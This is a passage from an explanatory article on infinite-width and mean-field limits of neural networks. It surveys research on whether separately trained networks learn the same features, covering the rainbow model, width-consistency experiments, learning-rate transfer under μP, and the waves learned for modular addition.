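With 100 inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1, and γ = 1, this strength rises to about 10. The increase is spread over the whole table, so each entry changes only a little. The kernel entry for two inputs with the same label goes from 0 to about 0.09, and the entry for two inputs with different labels goes from 0 to about −0.09. In the limit, every run ends with this same table.

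At width 128, however, two runs would typically differ by more than 0.09 in any single entry, so comparing them on one pair of inputs would give almost no evidence about whether they had learned the same thing. The label direction combines all 10,000 entries, so the learned strength of 10 along it would stand out clearly in both runs. Two runs can therefore agree on a layer's dominant directions at much smaller widths than they need to agree on each entry.

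### The rainbow model

The equations of Bordelon and Pehlevan are hard to solve for a realistic dataset. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) instead modelled the weights of trained networks without modelling the training. They wanted to explain why kernels agree between runs in every layer of a deep network.

Guth and colleagues' model relies on the fact that if two tables of activations have the same inner products between all their rows, one table is a rotation (or reflection) of the other. So when the first layers of two runs have nearly the same kernel, some rotation A nearly turns one run's activations into the other's. A neuron in the second layer computes the inner product of its weights with these activations, and applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves their inner product unchanged. They assume that the second-layer weights of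 the two runs come from the same distribution after one set is rotated by A. The second-layer kernels then agree by concentration, which gives a new rotation for the third layer, and so on through the network.

The rotation A is compatible with the preferred axes of a ReLU layer because it isn't applied to the signal before the ReLU. Each run applies its ReLUs along its own neuron axes, and A describes how the two sets of results are related afterwards. The neurons of each run are a large sample from the same distribution, so the particular axes hardly affect the geometry.

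Guth and colleagues prove that for a single layer of N independent neurons, the mean squared error of a kernel entry is at most c/N, where c does not depend on the dimension of the input. The error that remains after the best rotation shrinks more slowly, as N to the power −η, with

η = (α − 1) / (2(2α − 1)).

The exponent α measures how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one principal direction to the next. If the m-th direction has variance m^(−2), then η is 1/6, and halving the squared error takes 64 times as many neurons. In a deep network the layers' errors add up, but they all vanish as the widths grow. Matching neurons one to one instead of rotating gives a rate that worsens as the input dimension grows, which is another form of the problem of the 10³³ neurons.

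Guth and colleagues ran the tests on two image classifiers. One was a scattering network, a convolutional design with fixed spatial filters that learns only how to combine channels. The other was ResNet-18, a standard residual network. They trained each design at widths spanning a factor of 64 and measured how much each network still differed from a wide reference network after aligning the two by rotation.

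In the scattering networks, trained on CIFAR-10, the difference shrank with width in all seven hidden layers. This is better than the theorem guarantees, since the measured α was close to 1, where the guaranteed rate drops to zero. In the ResNet, trained on ImageNet, the difference shrank in most layers. The last few layers had not converged, because their difference was trending downward but was still about as large as the activations at the greatest width.

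In a more demanding test, Guth and colleagues replaced all the learned weights in one trained scattering network. They first measured the covariance of the weights in each layer, which records how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. Then, layer by layer, they drew new weights from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, rotating each layer to fit the one before.

| Widest scattering network on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
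|---|---|
| Trained normally | 92% |
| New random weights, original classifier rotated to fit | 85% |
| New random weights, classifier retrained | 89% |

The resampled networks keep most of the original network's accuracy, even though they contain none of its neurons. For this network, then, most of what training achieved lies in the weight distribution rather than in particular neurons. The margin over fixed features is less clear, because most fixed-kernel methods score below 83% on CIFAR-10 but Guth and colleagues cite one untrained kernel that reached 90%.

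The learned part of the distribution was also fairly simple. In a smaller scattering network with a layer of width 128, only about 30 directions in weight space mattered for accuracy, and runs with different seeds shared these directions after rotation. During training, the cloud of neurons stretched along the important directions, but the neurons' positions relative to one another hardly changed. One could practically recover the starting weights from the trained ones. So the runs shared the shape of the cloud, which the data determined, but not the individual neurons, which depended largely on the seed.

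The Gaussian version of the model failed on ImageNet at practical widths. Guth and colleagues connect this failure with reports of specialised neurons in ImageNet networks, and suggest using a mixture of several Gaussians, which would amount to clusters of neurons. They also note that success on CIFAR-10 depended on the scattering networks' fixed filters, because a single Gaussian can't produce the oriented spatial filters that ordinary convolutional networks learn.

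A larger limitation is that the rainbow model assumes the shared weight distribution and does not derive it from training. The assumption holds before training, when the weights of different layers are independent. Guth and colleagues say it is an open problem whether gradient descent preserves it, and their check on trained weights compared covariances, not whole distributions. Given a common distribution, the law of large numbers explains why two runs have similar activations, but the model does not explain why they have similar weight distributions. The mean-field equations do, as long as a real network stays close to them throughout training.

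### Where small differences can grow

The theorem of Mei and colleagues bounds how far a network of N neurons can drift from the mean-field prediction, but the bound grows exponentially with training time. At time T (the number of steps times the step size), it is about e^(CT)/√N for some constant C. If C is 1 and T is 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it takes nearly 500 million times as many neurons. Mei and colleagues did not expect to improve on this in general, because their theorem also covers unstable training.

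An unstable point is like a ridge between two valleys. Suppose that a random difference between two runs starts at 1/√N, where N is the network's width, and grows as e^(λt) near the ridge. It reaches size 1 at time ln N / (2λ), which is 2.4/λ at width 128 and 4.2/λ at width 4,096. Making the network 32 times wider therefore less than doubles the time for which the runs agree. Every finite network would fall to one side or the other, although an infinitely wide network with a perfectly balanced start would stay on the ridge forever.

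A single neuron on a ridge, where it could fall either way, doesn't make training runs disagree, because if half of the neurons fall each way in every run, the distribution is the same. Runs could disagree if the first neurons to fall change the landscape for the rest and the whole population follows them. Two runs could then reach different solutions at any practical width, as seems to happen when networks that learn modular arithmetic settle on different frequencies. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes a mechanism that could have this effect. In the networks it studies, neurons that begin to align with the target receive disproportionately large updates, so their early lead grows. The simplest mean-field theory leaves out this effect, and the test error it predicts falls much more slowly than that of the trained networks.

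Some unstable points amplify small displacements much less than this. Glasgow and colleagues studied targets that depend on a single direction of a d-dimensional input. Let α now be the cosine between a neuron's weights and that direction. It starts at about 1/√d and grows roughly as dα/dt = α^(k−1), where k is larger for targets that give less signal at the start. With d = 100 and k = 4, a typical neuron starts at 0.1 and takes about 50 units of time to align. Over that time, a small initial displacement grows by a factor of (1/0.1)³, or 1,000. A bound of the form e^t would allow a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

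The growth is this modest because neurons near such a point barely move, and the slope around them barely varies. Glasgow and colleagues also had to rule out exponential growth in the total error as neurons pass errors to one another, each adding a moderate amount. They did this for targets with k of at least 4, and proved that a network with width polynomial in d is wide enough to follow the limit until it has learned the target. But the proof requires at least d^(13k) neurons, which is 10⁵² for k = 4 and ten input dimensions.

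In simulations, they got much more favourable results. They compared narrow networks with much wider ones that contained the same starting neurons, looking for a target for which the approximation breaks down, and found none. In every example, once the width was large enough, the squared difference between the outputs shrank at least as fast as 1/N, even for targets that violated the assumptions of the proof. All of these networks had a single hidden layer, and the targets were simple.

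They did identify cases in which the limit should fail. If nothing restricts the length of the weight vectors, an infinitely wide network can learn by amplifying neurons that happen to start unusually well aligned. For k = 4 and 10,000 input dimensions, it could learn in about 100 units of time from neurons that start at a cosine of 0.1, ten times the typical value. Fewer than one neuron in 10²⁰ starts that well aligned, so no real network has any, and a finite network would need about 10,000 units of time.

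Neurons also may not stay independent over long training. Guth and colleagues cite a result by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden suggesting that after very long training, a network approximates its target better than independent draws would. This is probably because gradient descent corrects the error of the whole sum, so neurons shift to make up for gaps in the sample. The outputs of two runs could then differ by less than the √(2/N) estimate.

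Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the squared difference in outputs between a network of N neurons and the infinite network, for any length of training. The proof relies on the infinite network's loss falling fast enough, rather than on added noise or assumptions about the shape of the landscape near the solution. If the loss falls as t^(−3), for example, the bound shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many neurons.

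The bound applies only to the network's outputs and doesn't directly cover its features. In their earlier work, Glasgow and colleagues showed that for networks of this type, if the outputs stay close to the limit throughout training, the neurons also stay close to their partners. That result requires that no neuron is too sensitive to a small displacement, but some neurons can be too sensitive near an unstable point.

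## Testing whether real networks are close to the limit

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, and solving the limit's equations for a realistic network and dataset takes too much computation. Researchers instead train the same design at several widths and check whether the results converge. They can compare successive widths, such as 256 and 512, to see whether the difference shrinks as width grows. They can also treat the widest network as a stand-in for the limit and measure how much each narrower network differs from it.

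Neither comparison is conclusive. Shrinking differences don't guarantee that a limit exists. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … keep shrinking, yet their sum grows without bound. The widest network is also some distance from the limit, so measuring from it can make other networks seem closer to the limit than they are. If a network's distance from the limit falls as 1/√N, where N is the width, a network half as wide as the widest one will seem only 29% as far from the limit as it really is.

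### Agreement across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues made both comparisons for image classifiers and transformers in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They used μP, the scaling rule that keeps every layer learning features as the network widens. Most experiments repeated few or no training examples. The table shows roughly how wide a network had to be for its loss curve to match those of wider networks.

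| Task | Network | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small images) | ResNet-18 | one pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text with hidden words to fill in) | four-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

People use networks this wide, such as the language model GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288. But the reference design for the image classifiers had 64 channels, so the ImageNet result needed a network eight times as wide.

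On the two harder tasks, networks of different widths behaved alike early in training and then diverged, starting with the narrowest. The same happened when Vyas and colleagues trained larger transformers on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The width needed to match the limit therefore depends on how long training lasts.

Two networks can have the same loss but make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also followed individual predictions. They recorded the raw score each network gave the correct answer for a particular test image or hidden word. On all three tasks, these scores moved steadily closer to the widest network's as width increased.

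For the image classifiers, they then plotted the distribution of h, the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, across the neurons of a late layer. It was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, but its shape was nearly the same at every width. This supports the mean-field picture of neurons as draws from a common distribution, although the plot doesn't show how the same neurons respond to other inputs.

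The feature kernels also converged, and their CKA with the widest network's kernel rose towards 1. The transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other position, converged as well.

These are the study's most direct measurements of features, but they are weaker evidence that seeds agree than they may seem. The ResNet kernels that Vyas and colleagues display are averages over several sets of starting weights, so averaging had removed much of the variation between runs before the comparison. The comparison also used plain CKA, which can rise with width even for unrelated layers and depends mostly on a few dominant directions. The results show that the average representation changes little with width, at least in its main directions.

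How closely a finite network matches its limit also depends on the scaling rule. When Vyas and colleagues widened a small convolutional network, its test loss and kernel approached their limits at smaller widths under μP than under the scaling that leads to the lazy limit.

### Variance and bias

Random differences between runs account for only part of a narrow network's distance from the limit. Let f̄(x) be the average output on input x over many sets of starting weights, and let y be the correct answer. For squared error,

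average of (f(x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))².

The last term is the variance. Training many networks and averaging their outputs removes it. The bias of finite width is how much worse this average still does than the infinite-width network.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the infinite network gives 0.9. Half of the narrow networks give 0.65 and the other half give 0.75. The squared error is 0.0925 on average for a single narrow network, 0.09 for the average of the narrow networks' outputs, and 0.01 for the infinite network. Averaging removes only 0.0025 of the 0.0825 gap because all the narrow networks' outputs are too low.

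Vyas and colleagues found much the same in practice. Averaging narrow networks helped a little, but their bias was much larger than their variance, and one wide network beat an average of many narrow ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks. At large widths, single networks and averaged ones performed about equally well.

They traced the bias to the neural tangent kernel, which determines how a training step on one example changes the output on others. In a network of width N, this kernel varies between runs by about 1/√N, and its average differs from the infinite-width limit by about 1/N. Averaging over runs removes the variation but not this difference.

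The displacement slows learning. In the lazy limit, the loss at time t is

Σₖ cₖ e^(−2λₖt),

where cₖ is the part of the target that lies along the kernel's k-th direction and λₖ is the speed at which the network learns that direction. Take two directions, with speeds 1 and 0.1. If a wide network has 90% of the target in the fast direction, its loss at t = 2 is 0.084. If a narrow network has only 80% there, its loss is 0.149. In a small network learning a quadratic polynomial, Vyas and colleagues found that the speeds hardly changed with width, but that narrower networks had more of the target in the slow directions. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5m classifiers showed a similar pattern.

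Because of this bias, runs can agree with one another without being close to the limit. In the example with outputs of 0.65 and 0.75, two narrow networks differ by at most 0.1, but both are about 0.2 from the infinite network. When bias dominates, runs of the same width agree with one another much better than with the limit. Averaging over neurons could still explain their agreement, but the average they cluster around would be specific to their width.

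The measured variance also leaves out disagreement caused by data order. Vyas and colleagues gave every network in an average the same examples in the same order, so their runs differed only in their starting weights, while ordinary runs usually differ in both.

Networks of different widths agreed less when they trained repeatedly on the same data. Vyas and colleagues trained classifiers for many passes over 200,000 CIFAR-5m images and found that neither the bias nor the variance of the training loss vanished, even at the largest widths, though both came close to zero on test images. When they used 50,000 images and corrupted half of the labels, the variance was much larger, single networks of different widths differed noticeably, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. So the evidence for a common limit is strongest when networks see mostly fresh data and do not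 memorise individual examples.

### Why harder tasks need wider networks

For the two harder tasks, Vyas and colleagues fitted the training loss late in training to the curve D + C/N^p, where N is the width and D is the loss at infinite width. The fits were very good, which is some evidence that a limit exists, since the loss would otherwise keep drifting as networks widened. But the standard theory of small corrections to the mean-field limit predicts p = 1 for every task, and the fitted values were well away from 1 and differed between tasks.

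Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a model in which the exponent does depend on the task. It is a two-layer linear network with N features, each of which starts as a random mixture of the features of an infinite network. Two numbers describe the problem. The larger α is, the faster the infinite network's features weaken from one to the next. The smaller β is, the more of the target depends on weak features and the harder the task. For hard tasks (β below 1), the loss after t steps is roughly

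t^(−2β/(1+β)) + N^(−αβ),

leaving out constants and two smaller terms.

Early in training, the first term dominates. It does not contain N, so networks of all sizes have nearly the same loss. Later, the second term dominates, and the loss depends on network size. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.4, the two terms are equal at about t = N^1.05, so doubling the number of features roughly doubles how long a network's loss stays close to that of the infinite network. This matches the pattern Vyas and colleagues observed.

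The model also implies that getting closer to the limit can take many more features. After long training, halving the loss due to finite size takes about 3.2 times as many features when β = 0.4, but only 1.5 times as many for an easier task with β = 1.2. Feature learning speeds up training on hard tasks but doesn't improve the N^(−αβ) term. However, a network in this model can only change the strengths of the features it started with, so the model can't explain how a real network develops new ones.

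### Learning rates that transfer between widths

Developers of large models often use μP for hyperparameter transfer. They find the best learning rate for a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it for a wide one. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with transformers of different widths. With default settings, the best learning rate fell as the network widened, but under μP it stayed almost constant.

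If training approaches a limit as width grows, one would expect the best learning rate to transfer from narrow networks to wide ones. Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the best learning rate converges as width grows for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. But transfer saves computation only if the best learning rate is already close to its limit at small widths, which the existence of a limit doesn't guarantee.

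Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) showed in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* that if the loss at some width differs from its limit by *a*, the best learning rate is within about √*a* of its own limit. This is because the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate near its lowest point, so an error of *b* in the learning rate raises the loss by about *b*². In suitable units, a loss gap of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1 in the learning rate.

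In practice, the best learning rate often settles much faster than this. Ghosh and colleagues trained small transformers on Wikitext-103 at widths N from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially the best at every width, yet the gap between the loss and its limit shrank only as N^(−0.52). At that rate, the width-2,048 network, which they used as a stand-in for the limit, still had about 24% of the gap at width 128. So a stable learning rate is weak evidence that a network is close to its limit.

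Their explanation is that a few directions of weight change determine the best learning rate. At each training step, they split each layer's weight change into directions and ranked these by how much they changed the loss. Over the course of training, the top 60 directions in each layer produced most of the drop in loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions reduced the loss more in wider networks, especially late in training, but had little effect on which learning rate was best.

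This is closer to evidence about features, because it suggests that the most important part of learning is nearly independent of width. But Ghosh and colleagues compared how much the leading directions reduced the loss, not what the directions represented, so two networks could make the same progress while learning different features.

Ghosh and colleagues compared separate training runs of two-layer image classifiers. For each CIFAR-10 image, they measured how much a network relied on the leading directions to learn it, then listed the 5% of images with the highest reliance and the 5% with the lowest. The high-reliance lists, which contained visually simpler images, overlapped more across seeds and widths than the low-reliance lists. On the hardest 5% of images, the best learning rate also shifted clearly with width. If the pattern of overlap holds more generally, separate runs should agree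 most on the easy parts of a task.

Transfer can also fail under μP. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a sphere. The best learning rate converged no faster than the parabola argument guarantees. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this is because such networks need exponentially many neurons to approximate the target well, so networks of ordinary width may not follow the limit. In another example, the best learning rate at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

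The training algorithm also affects how many directions behave the same at every width. With Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each weight change over many directions, only about the top ten in the transformers did. A learning rate tuned at width 128 was then noticeably worse than the best one for wide networks. Muon still gave better overall performance, so good training does not require a small set of directions that behave the same at every width.

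It is also uncertain how much of the transfer is due to μP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that μP helps mainly early in training, and that making transfer last longer requires adjusting weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. One possible reason is that weight decay gradually erases the starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies them by 0.9999, so 37% of their original size remains after 10,000 steps. The sizes of the weights then depend mainly on the balance between decay and updates, which μP's starting scales do not control.

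### Loss curves that collapse

The loss curves of models of different sizes can also coincide once one rescales each curve by its final values. Such a collapse may look like evidence of a common limit, but it can follow from an ordinary scaling law. Bordelon and colleagues quote one from 2022, in which the loss of a model with M weights after t steps is

L∞ + A/t^r + B/M^q.

Here L∞ is the lowest achievable loss, and A, B, r and q are constants. Computing cost is roughly proportional to M × t. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when r times the second term equals q times the third. Let T be the training time that this rule gives for a model of a certain size. Dividing the loss above L∞ by its value at time T gives

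[q (t/T)^(−r) + r] / (q + r).

The model size M has dropped out, so all the curves coincide. A collapse would show that training progresses in a regular way as models and training times grow together. The models could still be far from any infinite limit, and they could have different features, since the formula describes only the loss.

### What infinite width can learn

These experiments compare networks at particular widths. A 2026 theorem addresses whether the infinite network can learn the same things as networks of manageable width. In the lazy limit it can't, because a lazy network needs impractically many examples to learn some simple rules that small networks can compute, such as whether an odd number of certain input bits are on. The mean-field limit might have the opposite flaw, since infinitely many neurons might let it learn things that no real network could.

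*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that it does not. The inputs are strings of d bits. The learner is Bayesian, so it starts from the distribution of random starting weights, gives more probability to weights that fit the examples, and draws a network from the resulting distribution instead of following gradient descent. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of d, such as d³, whereas 2^d is exponential.

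For a fixed depth, the infinite-width learner can provably learn a target from polynomially many examples if and only if a network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, can compute that target accurately. Bayesian learners of polynomial width can learn the same targets.

The proof measures a target's difficulty by the probability that a random network fits it. At width N this probability is about e^(−Ns), where Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy. For example, if s is 2, a random network of width 100 fits the target with probability about e^(−200). A target is learnable from polynomially many examples exactly when s grows at most polynomially with d.

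They get from an infinite network to a small one by subsampling, which means picking a limited number of neurons at random from the learned distribution. A simple case shows why this can work for every input at once. Suppose the output is an average over independent neurons, each contributing between −1 and 1. With 15,000 sampled neurons, the chance of an error above 0.1 on any given input is at most 2e^(−75). Adding this bound over all 2^100 possible 100-bit inputs shows that the chance of such an error on at least one of them is below 1%.

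A deep network is harder to subsample because the training data shape the distribution of its neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni split each layer's kernel into a few strong directions and many weak ones. They scale the kernel so that its strengths add up to at most 1, which means no more than 100 directions can have a strength of 0.01 or more. The small network keeps the sampled neurons' activity in the strong directions and replaces their activity in the weak ones with fresh random noise. Its output stays close to the infinite network's on every input.

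The reverse argument starts from a small network that computes the target. Replacing each of its neurons with many slightly varied copies produces a wide network that computes nearly the same function. Enough random wide networks resemble this one to keep s small.

The theorem removes one objection to using the mean-field limit, but it applies only under narrow conditions. It assumes a fixed depth, and the powers of d in its bounds grow with depth, so the bounds quickly become useless for deep networks. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical or that gradient descent finds the same solutions as Bayesian learning.

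The theorem also does not imply that separate runs learn the same features. It shows that some small network reproduces the infinite network's outputs, but not that training would find that network. The infinite-width Bayesian learner can itself be a mixture of several solutions, each with its own kernels, so two draws from it could represent the same inputs differently even with infinitely many neurons.

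### More data than neurons

In the standard limits, the network has far more neurons than examples, but in practice examples outnumber neurons, as Simon and colleagues point out. The CIFAR-5m classifiers of width 128 saw about 39,000 images for every channel, yet their loss curves nearly matched those of wider networks. Agreement across widths therefore doesn't require more neurons than examples.

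This is probably because early learning depends mostly on a few strong directions, which networks can share well before their kernels match entry by entry. This explanation fits the 60 directions that behaved the same across widths in Ghosh and colleagues' transformers.

The weaker directions matter more as training continues. Vyas and colleagues caution that they tested only increases in width with training time held fixed. If training time grows too, as it usually does for large models, the extra width may only offset the effect of longer training.

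The scaling law behind the collapse of loss curves shows how this could happen. If a developer always divides the computing budget optimally, the loss due to finite size stays in a fixed ratio to the loss due to finite training. If r and q are equal, finite size accounts for half of the loss above L∞ at the end of training, however large the model. The absolute gap to an infinite model still shrinks as models grow, but it doesn't shrink as a share of the loss above L∞.

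A large language model could therefore be close to an infinite-width limit in its common, easily learned features and far from it in the rare ones. Separate runs might still agree on the rare features if the variance between runs were small. Matching individual features across widths and seeds would test this, but neither Vyas and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues did so.

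## Testing whether the limit predicts which features are learned

Wide networks can learn similar features even when no one can predict those features in advance. Vyas and colleagues found that feature kernels converge as image classifiers widen, but they measured the kernels rather than predicting them. A limit theory explains which features networks learn only if one can derive them from the task by solving the limit's equations, before looking inside a trained network. Theorists have done this for a handful of simple tasks, most thoroughly for modular addition.

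### Addition on a clock

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. If p = 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. It scores each of the p possible answers.

The task became popular because networks trained on part of the addition table often show grokking, meaning that they memorise the training pairs early and only much later, rather suddenly, start to get unseen pairs right. Researchers who examined such networks found that a hidden neuron's incoming weights, listed in order of the number n that each responds to, follow the wave cos(2πkn/p + φ), where k is the frequency and φ the phase. For an odd prime p, there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, so three when p = 7.

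Waves suit the task because a network can combine them to give each candidate answer j the score cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. The table shows the totals for p = 7 when a network adds the scores from several frequencies k.

| Frequencies used | Score of the right answer | Highest score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
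| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but each extra frequency widens the margin.

### Deriving the waves from the task

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived such waves for a network with one hidden layer and the activation φ(z) = z². They assumed that training adds random noise to every step, shrinks the weights slightly, and continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The trained weights are then a draw from a Bayesian posterior. In the mean-field limit, each neuron's incoming weights w are an independent draw from a distribution proportional to exp(−S(w)), where

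S(w) = |w|² / (2σ_w²) − (σ_a² / 2N) ‖Σₓ t(x) φ(w · x)‖².

Here t(x) is the network's remaining error on input x, divided by the noise level σ². The constants σ_w and σ_a set how large the incoming and output weights would be without any data. The first term makes large weights unlikely, and the second makes a neuron more likely if its activation correlates with the remaining errors.

The errors depend in turn on the neurons. The distribution of w determines the feature kernel, the kernel determines the network's outputs, and the outputs determine t(x). The goal is to find a distribution of w that produces a t(x) which gives back the same distribution. This approach is called adaptive kernel theory because the kernel adapts to the task instead of staying fixed, as it does in the lazy limit.

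For most tasks the loop is hard to solve, but modular addition has symmetries that simplify it. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant leaves the addition table valid and only exchanges one frequency for another, so the task favours no frequency. Rubin and colleagues showed that the error therefore always has the same shape as the target, and only its size, a, can change. S(w) also splits into a separate part for each frequency. If Φ is the squared strength of one wave in a neuron, its part is proportional to

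Φ − u a² Φ² + c Φ³.

The number u rises as the noise falls, and c comes from an extra penalty on very large weights.

Values of Φ that make this expression low are likely. When the noise is strong, its only minimum is at Φ = 0, so neurons have no waves. With less noise, a second minimum appears at a large value of Φ, separated from the first by a ridge. When (ua²)² reaches 4c, the two minima are equally deep and some neurons learn the wave. Hardly any have a wave of intermediate strength, so the features appear suddenly. Rubin and colleagues compare the change to droplets forming in a vapour. The first waves reduce the error, which reduces the benefit of adding more, so over a range of noise levels some neurons have a given wave and others don't. In their numerical solution for a modulus of 401 and a width of 1,000, this mixed stage began at a noise level of about 0.227 and ended at about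 0.175, and the error fell by about 30% in between.

The calculation explains the waves better than it explains grokking. It includes every pair in the addition table, so the network has no unseen pairs to generalise to. It also describes how the network changes with noise, not over training time. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. The result is exact only in a joint limit where the width grows as the fourth power of the modulus, so doubling the modulus takes 16 times as many neurons.

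The predicted waves, including their arbitrary phase, match those that Gromov had found in trained networks. To compare numbers, Rubin and colleagues used a different target, the input's component along one direction in a 150-dimensional space plus a small cubic correction in that component. They trained 200 networks, starting from a width of 700 and 3,000 examples and then scaling everything up together. For these settings, the theory's critical value corresponds to a noise level of 0.18. The trained networks began to learn the cubic part at about that level, and the change became sharper in larger networks.

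The theory also predicted that individual neurons' alignments with the target direction would form a single peak around zero before the transition, and that further peaks would appear near +1 and −1 at the transition. The measured distribution approached this prediction as the networks grew. Rubin and colleagues estimated that a fixed kernel would have needed about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

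### A race inside each neuron

To make their equations for modular addition solvable, Rubin and colleagues chose a penalty that treats every frequency separately. The equations therefore allow a neuron to carry several waves at once. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports only one wave per neuron in networks trained with a standard optimiser. The main example, a network with 512 ReLU neurons, learned all 529 pairs for p = 23 and contained all 11 frequencies. The neurons sharing a frequency had phases spread evenly round the circle, and the waves had similar strengths.

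Each neuron's output weights, one for each possible answer, formed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase. When the activation is a square, this happens because squaring a wave doubles its phase and the output weights have to match. Each neuron contributes the useful wave cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p) and two unwanted waves that depend on its phase φ. When the phases are evenly spread, the unwanted waves cancel across neurons. Adding up all frequencies leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the true peak is at 2 and the false ones are at 3 and 1.

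He et al. checked that an analysis using squared activations also applies to ReLU networks. They replaced the ReLU in trained networks with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with z² or |z| but fell with z or z³ to about 4%, chance level for 23 possible answers. A ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the evenly spread phases cancel the z/2 term.

Before training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency in small amounts. He and colleagues derived how each one grows while the weights are still small. Let α be a wave's strength in the incoming weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. Then, approximately,

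dα/dt = 2p α β cos D and dβ/dt = p α² cos D,

while D moves towards zero, faster for stronger waves. Alignment speeds up growth, and growth speeds up alignment.

Small differences in starting strength therefore grow during training. Suppose two waves in the same neuron are already aligned, with output strengths of 1.1 and 1.0, and each has an incoming strength √2 times its output strength. By the time the stronger wave has grown to 100 times its starting strength, the weaker one has grown to only 10 times its own, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11. He et al. call this a lottery because the starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

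They also tracked how the frequencies in each neuron competed during grokking, using 75% of the pairs for training and strong weight decay. At first, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, and the network memorised the training pairs. Next, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly brought test accuracy towards 100%. These stages describe how learning unfolds over training, which the equilibrium theory does not.

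### What stays the same across seeds

He and colleagues report that the waves emerged in every run from random starting weights. The seed determines which frequency and phase each neuron learns. Tiny differences determine the outcome for each neuron, but neurons do not influence one another early in training, so their frequencies and phases should even out over a wide layer.

The effect of width is easy to estimate if each neuron independently picks a random phase and one of the 11 frequencies with equal probability.

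| Width | Neurons per frequency | Frequencies missing from a run, on average | Phase gap between a neuron and its closest match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 1.4 | about 60° |
| 110 | 10 | 0.0003 | about 18° |
| 512 | 47 | practically none | about 4° |

At width 22, two runs would often use different sets of frequencies, and many neurons would lack a good match. The predicted neuron distribution lies on 11 circles, which a few hundred neurons can cover densely. At width 512, nearly every neuron would therefore have a close match, since a gap of 4° means a cosine similarity of 0.998. But a modulus of 401 has 200 frequencies, and a layer of 512 neurons would miss about 15 of them. The width needed for features to recur thus depends on how many features the task has. Counting frequencies over many seeds at small widths would test these figures.

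Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported in 2023 that something similar happens with other mathematical groups, such as the set of ways to rearrange five cards. There, irreducible representations take the place of waves. These are sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the rearrangements combine. The researchers could describe all the features a network could learn, but which of them a given network learned, and in what order, varied from run to run. Greater width might remove this variation too, though less reliably, because representations of different sizes are not interchangeable in the way that frequencies are. Few or no neurons might learn some of them.

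Networks can also use the same waves in different ways. In the clock algorithm, the useful wave has the same strength for every pair of inputs. In the pizza algorithm, its strength depends on x − y, which produces the false peaks at 2x and 2y. In *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for interpretability researchers, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan note that the mean-field solution and the best-known analysis of a trained network differ in this way. They also describe the result of Rubin and colleagues as a complete explanation of what each neuron does. That is too strong, because the main numerical comparison with trained networks used the cubic target, not modular addition.

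### Neurons trained one at a time

The derivations all assume that a neuron responds to the others only through their combined effect, as in propagation of chaos. Vaintrob and Greenspan tested this assumption by training a wide network with one hidden layer on a target that depends on two inputs. Each neuron then has two incoming weights, so one can plot it as a point. The trained neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf.

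Next, Vaintrob and Greenspan froze this network and used its output as a fixed background. They then trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each from its own random start, to reduce the error that the background left. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss to the original. Such a match is not automatic, because the new neurons did not line up with the background when it came from a network closer to the lazy regime.

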